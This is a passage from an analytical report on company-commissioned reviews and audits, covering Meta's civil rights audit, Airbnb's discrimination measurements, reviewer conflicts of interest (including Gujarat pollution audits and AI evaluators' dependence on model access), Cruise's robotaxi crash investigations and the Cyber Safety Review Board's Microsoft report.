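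By then, more than 900 companies had joined an advertising boycott of Facebook over hate speech, according to AP's *Facebook civil rights audit*. Rashad Robinson, the president of Color Of Change, one of the groups behind the boycott, told AP, "What we get is recommendations that they end up not implementing." In Facebook's *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020), Sandberg welcomed the auditors' candour but said the company would not make every change they wanted.

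### How Meta counted its progress

Meta (2021) listed 117 "recommendations and actions" from the audit. It classed 65 as implemented, 42 as in progress or ongoing, eight as under evaluation and two as declined. The total included steps that Facebook had already taken or begun during the audit. Engadget noted that the undecided and declined items involved some of the most contentious issues in the audit. A simple count doesn't reflect this, because a staff training course and a rule about politicians' posts each count as one item.

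In March 2023, *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) reported that 97 of the 117 recommendations had "either been implemented or represent ongoing work". Another 11 were in progress, three were under evaluation, and Meta had declined six. The update grouped "ongoing" work with the finished items, whereas Meta had previously grouped it with the unfinished ones, so the rise from 65 to 97 doesn't measure how much work Meta completed in between.

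Roy Austin, the vice president for civil rights whom Facebook had promised to hire, led the team that wrote the 2021 report, so the company's own employees were counting its progress. They also had a professional stake in civil rights, and there were only nine of them in a company of nearly 70,000, according to Axios' *Meta's civil rights chief aims to "turn the knob" for good* (2022). They acknowledged in the report that Meta could not "assess or address what it can't measure", and said that the company would begin studying whether users' experiences differed by race. Their counts record what Meta did, and don't show whether any group of users faced less discrimination or harassment as a result.

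### What survived in January 2025

Some of the gains were soon lost. The auditors had called Facebook's Responsible Innovation team, which helped product developers anticipate harm, a positive development, but Meta disbanded it in 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

Meta dropped many more of these measures in one week in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. It ended its US fact-checking programme, according to *Meta abandons racial diversity programs in right-wing shift* (2025). The auditors had objected to exempting politicians from fact-checking, and this change exempted everyone on Facebook in the United States. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Fortune (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill, although Holocaust denial and some stereotypes remained banned.

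Meta ended its diversity programmes that Friday. Managers no longer had to interview candidates from underrepresented groups, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Retreats From Diversity and Inclusion, Appeasing Trump* (2025), and the chief diversity officer moved to another role. The company also stopped seeking out minority-owned suppliers and confirmed that it had already dropped its goals for hiring women and ethnic minorities, according to HuffPost's *Meta Kills Diversity Initiatives, Greenlights Hate Speech, Deletes 'Trans' Theme From App*. In 2020 the auditors had listed supplier spending and goals for more diverse leadership among the audit's achievements.

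Austin announced his departure the same day, Axios (2025) reported. Members of his team were to "continue their work" in different parts of the company, according to The Verge's *Meta’s head of civil rights is leaving*. Meta may therefore have kept some of the expertise, but without the central office that the auditors had pushed for. The advertising restrictions were more secure than most of the other gains because they came from a legal settlement. Meta later developed a system with the US Department of Justice to distribute housing advertisements more fairly, and in 2023 it planned to extend it to job and credit advertisements.

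Meta's counts would not necessarily reveal such reversals. In its updates on BSR's recommendations, Meta says it will provide no further information on items it has marked complete, so the published total would stay the same if it later undid one of them.

### Airbnb measured the harm

Murphy had led a similar review for Airbnb two years before starting at Facebook. *Belong Anywhere?*, a law journal article, describes how Black travellers were reporting that hosts turned them away, and how outside researchers had tested hosts with profiles that differed only in having white-sounding or black-sounding names. Airbnb approached Murphy in late May 2016 and published the results in September.

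Airbnb's review was less independent than the Facebook audit. An internal working group with senior staff from 18 departments produced the report, *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* (Murphy, 2016). It reads largely as a list of things Airbnb had already agreed to do, so acceptance was never in doubt. Several commitments were specific enough for outsiders to check. From 1 November 2016, everyone using the site would have to agree to treat others without bias. By January 2017, guests would be able to book one million listings through Instant Book, a feature that confirms a reservation without the host's approval. Airbnb also set up a permanent team of engineers, data scientists, researchers and designers to work on discrimination.

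In 2018 Airbnb began hiding guests' profile photos until a host had accepted the booking, according to The Spokesman-Review. In the company's review of its progress the next year, Murphy said that Airbnb "did not allow my recommendations to gather dust on a shelf". Murphy had followed up regularly and knew the work well, but was not an entirely external verifier. West Savali's *Airbnb Works To Clean Up Its Reputation For Racial Discrimination* describes Murphy as a senior adviser to the company.

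In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, which measures whether guests in the United States fare differently depending on their perceived race. Color Of Change says it negotiated the project, and other civil rights and privacy groups helped develop it. For the first results, Airbnb took a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judged each guest's perceived race from their first name and profile photo, according to Fortune (2022). Perceived race is the right measure because a host who discriminates is reacting to the race they think a guest is.

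The main measure in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* is the booking success rate, the share of attempted reservations that end in a confirmed booking.

| Guests perceived as | Success rate in 2021 | Success rate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian, or Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% for each group | 95.7–95.8% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

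Between 2021 and 2023, the share of booking attempts that failed fell from 8.6 to 5.2 percent for Black guests and from 5.9 to 3.8 percent for white guests. The gap narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, which Airbnb accurately describes as "nearly cut in half". But Black guests' relative disadvantage shrank by much less than half. Their attempts were about 46 percent more likely to fail than white guests' in 2021, and still about 37 percent more likely in 2023.

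Airbnb attributes the improvement mainly to two changes. It let more guests qualify for Instant Book, and it made pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Both explanations are plausible, and Instant Book had been part of Murphy's plan in 2016. But Airbnb had no comparison group without the changes, so it can't say how much each one contributed. The measurements also began five years after the review, so they don't show what the earlier measures achieved, including the decision to hide photos.

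The success rate also misses some kinds of discrimination, such as rude treatment during a stay, and people who gave up on Airbnb before trying to book. Still, the data helped Airbnb find a cause that could disadvantage guests without anyone intending it. Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews from past hosts, and guests without reviews had more trouble booking, so Airbnb made it easier for people to receive a review when a companion had made the reservation.

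Airbnb ran the study itself, so the evidence of an effect lacks full outside verification. This is less worrying because the civil rights groups were involved and Airbnb was willing to publish an embarrassing gap. The latest figures in the reports listed on Airbnb's website, in its *2024 update* (2024), are for 2023, so it is not clear whether the gap has continued to close.

### Why Airbnb got further

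Murphy led the reviews at both Airbnb and Facebook, so the choice of reviewer probably doesn't explain the difference. The arrangements around the reviews differed more.

| | BSR's review of Meta | Facebook's civil rights audit | Airbnb's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reviews | Three updates by Meta | Three reports by the auditors, then updates by Meta | Reports in 2019, 2022 and 2024, with Murphy following up |
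| Named owner | None in Meta's response | Sandberg, then Austin | A permanent product team |
| Deadlines | Target dates for some items | Dates for some commitments | Dates for early commitments |
| Outcome data | None in the updates | None in the progress counts | Booking success by perceived race |
| Outside pressure | Oversight Board and rights groups | Civil rights groups, Congress and advertisers | Users, civil rights groups and regulators |

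Outside pressure may have led Facebook to start and publish its audit, but it did not change the company's decision on Trump's posts. Pressure can also change direction, as Meta's retreat in 2025 suggests. Making an executive responsible for the work helped while Austin was there, but an executive can only do what the company's leaders allow. At Airbnb the recommendations suited the business, because every extra booking earns the company money. Facebook's auditors were asking Zuckerberg to overrule a president and to change a position on free speech that he had defended in public. A better timetable probably would not have made up for that.

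These explanations are tentative, because three cases are too few to separate one influence from another. The cases also can't show how often companies comply in general, because all three left an unusually full public record, and a company that ignored its reviewer would have little reason to publish progress reports. Two of the three also involve the same company. To estimate a compliance rate, researchers would need a list of commissioned reviews that included the secret ones, and someone would have to check what happened after each. Regulators acted after the Cruise report, but most reviews get no such follow-up.

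Other companies could copy Airbnb's measurement more easily than the rest of its approach. Content moderation is harder to measure than bookings because people disagree about which posts break the rules. But Meta told BSR that it already had "a robust accuracy program" to check decisions by moderators and algorithms, including those on Arabic posts, so it must have some idea of how often those decisions are wrong. If Meta published its error rates for Arabic and Hebrew every year, outsiders would learn more from them than from a count of completed recommendations.

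## Does paying the reviewer bias the review?

Facebook hired BSR again after the Myanmar assessment, and Microsoft went back to Covington five years after the AnyVision audit. Both reviewers had reason to hope for more work from the client, though neither example shows that a reviewer softened a finding to get it.

### Where the conflicts come from

The fee is the most obvious conflict of interest, though often not the most serious. If the company agrees to a fixed fee in advance and pays it whatever the report says, a harsh reviewer earns as much as a gentle one. The risk of bias is greater if the company can withhold part of the fee after reading a draft.

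A reviewer whose fee is guaranteed may still want future contracts, either from the same company or from others that can read the report and may prefer a more lenient reviewer.

Many reviewers also sell other services. A law firm might investigate a company one year and defend it in court the next, and the court case could earn it far more than the investigation. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites research that found private auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative chances to sell the client something else.

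Membership dues create a similar conflict for an organisation like BSR, which is a business network as well as a consultancy. Losing one member over a harsh review would probably not hurt it much, but making its members generally nervous probably would.

Personal ties can also bias a review. A reviewer may have worked for the company, have friends there, own its shares or want a job there. Laura Murphy vouched for Airbnb's progress while serving as its senior adviser. Share ownership is a particular problem in AI because so many experts hold equity in the leading companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would therefore bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them take part if they disclose their holdings.

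Finally, the reviewer needs access to the company's documents, systems and staff. The company controls all of these whether or not it pays.

### A small model

Suppose a reviewer has found something damaging and is thinking about softening it. A purely self-interested reviewer will do so if

Δp × V > q × C

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of future work from softening the review, V is the value of that work, q is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and C is the reviewer's loss if that happens.

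Suppose a consultancy finds that managers ignored safety warnings for a year, and considers writing that they "did not always respond promptly". The gentler wording would raise its chance of winning the next contract, worth $500,000 in profit, from 40 to 60 percent. The expected gain is 0.2 × $500,000, or $100,000. If someone exposed the softening, the consultancy would lose $1 million of business from other clients. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the expected cost is $50,000, so the consultancy gains by softening the finding. At 10 percent it breaks even. At 20 percent, perhaps because the company has promised to publish the evidence, the expected cost is $200,000, and the consultancy does better to report the finding honestly.

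The formula omits the current fee because the consultancy receives it either way. The model also leaves out conscience and the possibility that reviewers are being soft without realizing it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the law had required plants there with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution.

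The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, so q was close to zero. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings.

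The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement made four changes, each altering a term in the model.

| Change | Details | Term altered |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor | Δp falls, because a plant cannot rehire a lenient auditor |
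| Central payment | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool | Δp falls, because pay no longer depends on pleasing the plant; C may rise, because auditors have better-paid work to lose |
| Back-checks | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks | q rises |
| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | C rises, by up to 17,500 rupees per audit |

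The higher flat rate also covered the cost of actually taking the measurements, which the model ignores.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers unannounced to a sample of plants under the old arrangement. At these plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The misreporting was especially blatant for airborne particles, where auditors reported 93 percent of plants as compliant but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

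The new arrangement made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Some continued, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors.

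Plants under the new arrangement then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

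Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits worked because the regulator was ready to act on them, and the way it set penalties probably explains this pattern. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small breaches but usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

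### Was it the payment?

The experiment cannot show whether being paid by plants biased the auditors, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. Auditors may have become more honest because plants no longer paid them, because plants no longer chose them, or because somebody was checking their work.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have won business despite the back-checks. Without the back-checks, a plant could have bribed its auditor even though the auditor's official pay came from the pool.

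Two findings hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement, where the plant still hired and paid them. Both findings concern checking and its consequences rather than who pays the auditor, and the Gujarat experiment can't prove that a company's money corrupts its reviewer.

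### Who paid for 17,000 factory audits

The supply-chain study by Short and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, though it was not an experiment. Many clothing, toy and electronics brands send "social auditors" to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. One of the world's largest auditing firms gave the researchers its records on condition of anonymity. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results.

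The average audit reported 6.5 violations. When the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations, or about 0.6 fewer per audit. They reported 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before. All-male teams also reported fewer violations than teams that included women.

Auditors' training mattered about as much as who paid them. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses were associated with the same difference as who paid. The courses taught skills such as spotting a falsified payroll. Graduate degrees made no significant difference. In a second paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions also improved more when the auditors were highly trained.

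These are correlations, and payment was only a background variable in the study. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and people at the auditing firm said the decision didn't depend on a factory's record. That makes a misleading result less likely but doesn't rule one out. The study also had no back-checks, so the researchers couldn't tell whether auditors had missed violations or the factories were in better shape on the day of the audit.

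An 8 percent difference is small compared with the false readings in Gujarat, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. Under the old arrangement, a Gujarat plant chose its auditor as well as paying, whereas a supplier that paid for a social audit usually hadn't decided to have one and probably hadn't chosen the auditor. Letting a company choose its reviewer may therefore bias the review more than having the company pay.

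Research on credit ratings also suggests that the prospect of future business can influence a review. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Reputation, duty and damaging findings

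A company that commissions a review to win back trust needs a reviewer whom people believe, so softening a report could lose the reviewer future work, which would make Δp negative. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even under Gujarat's old arrangement, but evidently this was not enough to keep most auditors honest. The researchers expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few reviewers, as in AI, but add that recent US history shows even very concentrated markets failing without a regulator's oversight.

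Professional duty is harder to fit into the model. Breaching it can trouble a reviewer even if nobody finds out, and a conscientious lawyer may care more about that duty than about any contract. The training results are consistent with this, but the courses may simply have made auditors better at finding things. Duty also offers little protection against bias that a reviewer doesn't notice. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

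The strongest reply to the concern about bias is that paid reviewers have embarrassed their clients. Article One and the civil rights auditors embarrassed Facebook, and Covington embarrassed Microsoft over Unit 8200.

So payment doesn't guarantee a gentle report, but it may still make one more likely. These cases don't rule that out, because nobody knows what the reviewers would have written without a fee, and companies can keep their worst reviews secret. The model would also predict honesty in some of these cases. The Guardian's reporters held leaked Microsoft documents, so a false all-clear from Covington would have carried a high risk of exposure.

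### From factories to one-off inquiries

Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the supply-chain study covers a one-off inquiry into a scandal. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, although they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors.

An inquiry is more vulnerable to bias than a pollution measurement in one respect, because its judgments are harder to check. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and repeat a reading with the same equipment, but nobody can recheck BSR's judgment that Facebook was only "linked" to the violence in Myanmar in that way. A second team would need the same access, and the two teams might reasonably disagree even if both were honest. Reviewers can also soften a report through emphasis alone, without making a false statement that others could identify.

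Other differences favour the inquiry over the Gujarat audits. Some of the facts are already public, and victims and journalists will read whatever the company publishes. A large law firm is paid enough to do the work properly, whereas Gujarat's auditors often charged less than the measurements cost. And a company that volunteers for a review may want to learn something, while most of the plants needed an audit only to comply with the law.

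The general lesson, that reviewers respond to who chooses them and whether anyone checks their work, carries over. But the figures are specific to Gujarat, so they don't show that 29 percent of a consultancy's findings are false or that a central fund would remove four-fifths of the bias.

Rotating reviewers would also be more expensive in AI. Learning how a company trains and monitors its models takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have much to learn about each client. But familiarity can also weaken reviews, judging by the 4 percent drop when social auditors returned to a factory.

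### Why refusing the fee is not enough

V does not have to be money in the model. For an AI evaluator, it could be the next invitation, early use of an unreleased model, or data that no other researcher has. METR refuses even donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it still needs those companies to give it access.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and noted that several companies gave it free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), as in the Hugging Face report, that its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It had offered them a "silent exit", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims.

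Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally charges a fair market rate, because evaluators should be properly paid. It refuses work where payment depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the hope of another contract, and Apollo needs access as much as METR does.

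Refusing fees can also weaken a review. Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limits its hiring. If training matters as much as the supply-chain study suggests, a team that takes no fees and has too few experts could miss more problems than a paid team would play down.

Reviewers may find it harder to avoid depending on companies for access than for fees. A law firm that loses one client has many others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and an evaluator that they all shut out cannot study those models from the inside. Paying reviewers from a common pool would not remove this dependence. In Gujarat, the plants under the new arrangement had to use the auditor they were given, and a plant that submitted no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity. A company that commissions a review voluntarily faces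 no such penalty, so it could pay into a pool and still refuse to let a reviewer in.

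## How do commissioned reviews compare with public investigations of the same event?

The UN mission and BSR both studied Myanmar, but they asked such different questions that their findings are hard to compare. The reviews of a 2023 crash in San Francisco are easier to compare. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired a law firm and an engineering firm to examine the crash. Two California agencies, the federal road safety regulator and the Justice Department investigated the same events, and most of their conclusions are public.

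### Why the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over the woman and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Then it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise asked the engineering consultancy Exponent to identify the technical cause. Exponent inspected the car, studied its video and sensor data, and met Cruise's engineers. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes Exponent's analysis as an annex to the law firm's report.

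Exponent traced the dragging to the software's mistake about where the car had hit the woman. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact when the car had hit her head-on. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its digital map, the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop, and the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only when one rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software registered a fault.

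Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. When Cruise released the analysis, it wrote that Exponent's account of the causes was consistent with its own, but it did not mention the unfavorable comparison with an attentive driver. Exponent finished its work in December 2023. Cruise had already recalled the collision software in 950 driving systems by then, according to its November recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

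Readers can check only some of the reasoning, because Cruise blacked out what it considered confidential business information, including parts of the description of how its cars detect a collision. Stanford CIS (2024) criticized the redactions and pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent warned that it had relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee they were complete.

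### What Quinn Emanuel found

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, investigated what Cruise had told officials about the crash. Cruise and GM hired it on 25 October 2023. The day before, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV had accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and files, collected more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and reported in three months.

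The review Cruise commissioned found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Notes from a preparatory meeting described the dragging as "the biggest issue", but nobody from Cruise raised it in any of that day's four briefings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions that followed.

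The internet connection faltered in three of the briefings. In the NHTSA briefing, the engineer showing the video also paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it. The officials asked nothing about the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not bring it up. The video played properly only in the last briefing, for the city's transport, police and fire departments. Those officials noticed the car move, had Cruise replay the video up to half a dozen times, and asked whether the woman was underneath.

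Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had left the drafting to a paralegal, who told the lawyers that he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first report on 3 October. In the follow-up report about a week later, Cruise said it had nothing new to report. It disclosed the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

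Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that Cruise's employees intended to mislead anyone. Its main argument was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the briefing, which would have made little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the same video from the DMV.

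The lawyers acknowledged what they could not settle. They did not interview any regulators, and a forensic search of the engineer's computer could not show which video the DMV had seen. One Cruise employee, like the DMV, recalled that it was not the full video. The lawyers also included remarks that a more protective firm might have left out, such as one witness's recollection of hearing that a colleague had come out of the DMV briefing saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

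Cruise published the lawyers' report in full, although every page was marked as privileged, and promised to act on all the recommendations.

### What the public bodies found

NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks after the crash. About a week later, the California DMV imposed the first sanction, an *Order of Suspension* (2023) that took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads. The DMV complained that Cruise's silence about the dragging had kept the department from judging whether the cars were safe. The DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency.

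The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, had a similar complaint. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and then claiming in a blog post to have "proactively shared information". A company can break the CPUC's rule against misleading the commission without intending to.

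Cruise offered to settle for $75,000. The judge told the company to explain why it should not pay $112,500, to file Quinn Emanuel's report, and to produce a witness who knew the report well. Cruise raised its offer to $112,500, and the CPUC approved it in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA's *Consent Order* asserts that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both of its incomplete reports.

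The Justice Department went furthest, bringing a criminal charge. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that in November 2024 Cruise accepted a charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The company paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, so prosecutors will not pursue the charge if Cruise meets their conditions for three years.

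| Question | Commissioned reports | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car drag the woman? | The software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact | No technical analysis of their own in these orders and settlements |
| Did Cruise know before it reported to NHTSA? | Yes, more than 100 employees did | Yes |
| Did Cruise offer the CPUC the video on 3 October? | An employee said so, and internal messages gave some support | The CPUC's analyst said no |
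| Did Cruise intend to mislead? | The evidence so far did not establish it | Cruise admitted intent over its written report to NHTSA |
| Were its reports on other crashes complete? | Outside the scope | Four were not |

### Did Cruise mean to mislead its regulators?

The commissioned review and the public investigation agree on nearly everything that happened, but they differ on intent, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust the company again.

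The two accounts can be partly reconciled. In its website summary of the lawyers' report, Cruise wrote that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators "during its oral briefings on October 3". The criminal charge concerned the written report that Cruise filed that afternoon. Employees could have intended in good faith to show the video that morning, and someone could still have decided later to omit the dragging from the written report.

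But Quinn Emanuel's own conclusion was broader than Cruise's summary. It covered regulators and the accident in general, and the lawyers had examined the written reports closely. They knew that a senior Cruise lawyer had to approve the first report and had discussed the dragging in a preparatory meeting that same morning. They also had a later draft answer for a staff meeting, in which Cruise's lawyers defended leaving the dragging out by arguing that the report only had to notify NHTSA of a crash. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the rule, but still attributed the omission to misunderstanding and weak oversight.

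The admission does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong. A deferred prosecution agreement is negotiated, and a company may accept a charge it thinks it could beat because a trial would cost more. In their announcement, the prosecutors do not identify anyone who formed the intent. NHTSA also had the full video about an hour before it received the false report, so any concealment was incomplete.

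Still, Quinn Emanuel's clients were facing a Justice Department inquiry when the firm wrote its report, and a finding of intent could have been extremely expensive for them. A reader in January 2024 would have been right to trust the report's timeline, which the public bodies later largely confirmed, and to be more sceptical of its judgment about motive. The lawyers had qualified that judgment with the words "to date", but readers who saw only the headline finding could easily have taken it for an acquittal.

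### What did legal powers add?

The public investigations added little about the Cruise crash itself. The DMV asked Cruise to provide a root-cause analysis before it would restore the company's permits, and the CPUC made Cruise file the report that the company had commissioned.

In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), the city's lawyers wrote that the two commissioned reports were not an accurate or complete account, and that no settlement should rely on them alone. They objected particularly to Quinn Emanuel's use of the briefing for city officials as evidence of Cruise's good faith. The agency was hardly neutral, since Cruise's staff regarded it as a frequent adversary, but this objection was reasonable because Quinn Emanuel had drawn that conclusion without interviewing the officials who were there.

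The CPUC declined to investigate further, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Its judge reasoned that a settlement would free staff to supervise Cruise instead of litigating against it. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it meant that the commission relied on an account Cruise had paid for after fining the company for giving an incomplete one.

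The public bodies supplied the regulator's account of a disputed phone call. A Cruise employee told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered by phone on 3 October to show the video to a CPUC analyst, and that she had declined. In a declaration filed with the CPUC (2023), the analyst stated that the employee had neither shown nor offered any video and had not mentioned the dragging. An evidentiary hearing might have established who was right, but the parties settled before one took place.

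NHTSA's involvement also led Cruise to review all its past crash reports. The company amended four that lacked necessary details about how its system had performed, though none of the four involved a severe injury. Quinn Emanuel had found that the reporting process was badly run, which was reason to suspect that other reports were incomplete, but the firm's brief covered only the crash of 2 October.

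The public investigations added most by imposing consequences on Cruise. Quinn Emanuel had recommended that a senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, but Cruise could have dropped the practice once the publicity faded. NHTSA imposed requirements for at least two years: a plan for better crash reporting, regular figures on mileage, software changes and traffic violations, and a meeting every 90 days. Prosecutors required a safety compliance programme and annual reports. These duties soon had little left to apply to, because GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

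The commissioned review and the public investigations also helped each other. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for running a thorough internal investigation, publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents under a limited waiver. So a company under investigation by prosecutors has a selfish reason to commission an honest review. Its lawyers also have a reason to be careful, since prosecutors may interview the same witnesses. There is less reason to expect such candour from a law firm whose work no one with legal powers is likely to check.

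### Microsoft's explanation of the Exchange Online hack

In the summer of 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government got into email accounts on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*, and read the messages of senior US officials. They had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to mark digital passes as genuine. The key let them forge passes to other people's mailboxes.

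Microsoft investigated the theft internally and published its own explanation on 6 September 2023, rather than commissioning outsiders to explain it publicly. It wrote that a system holding the key had crashed in April 2021, and that an error had left the key in the saved record of the crash. Engineers had then moved that record to a less protected network. Microsoft said the most probable route was that the hackers found the record there after breaking into an engineer's account, but acknowledged that it no longer had the logs to prove this.

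The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, then examined the same intrusion. President Biden had ordered the Board's creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents, and CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* describes this as its third review. The Board learned that Microsoft had never found a crash record containing the key. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its September 2023 post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, six months after publishing it and after the Board had asked repeatedly whether it planned to.

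The Board published its report that April. It concluded that nobody, including Microsoft, knew how the hackers had obtained the key. A customer who believed the September post's account of a crash would have thought that Microsoft had identified the hole and closed it.

The Board was also much harsher on Microsoft. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board's conclusions that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The Board's reasons included the slow correction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised.

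The Board achieved this without subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, as it might have with a reviewer it had hired, but it had not chosen the Board, could not narrow the Board's questions and had no veto over the report. At least in this case, that independence seems to have mattered more than the power to compel evidence. The Board had its own conflicts of interest to manage, since its private members came from the technology industry and its usual deputy chair worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors.

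The Board was less independent of the government. In January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and the dismissed members never published their findings. Several Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the Board. A government can apparently avoid an awkward review by dismissing the reviewers, much as a company can by not commissioning one.

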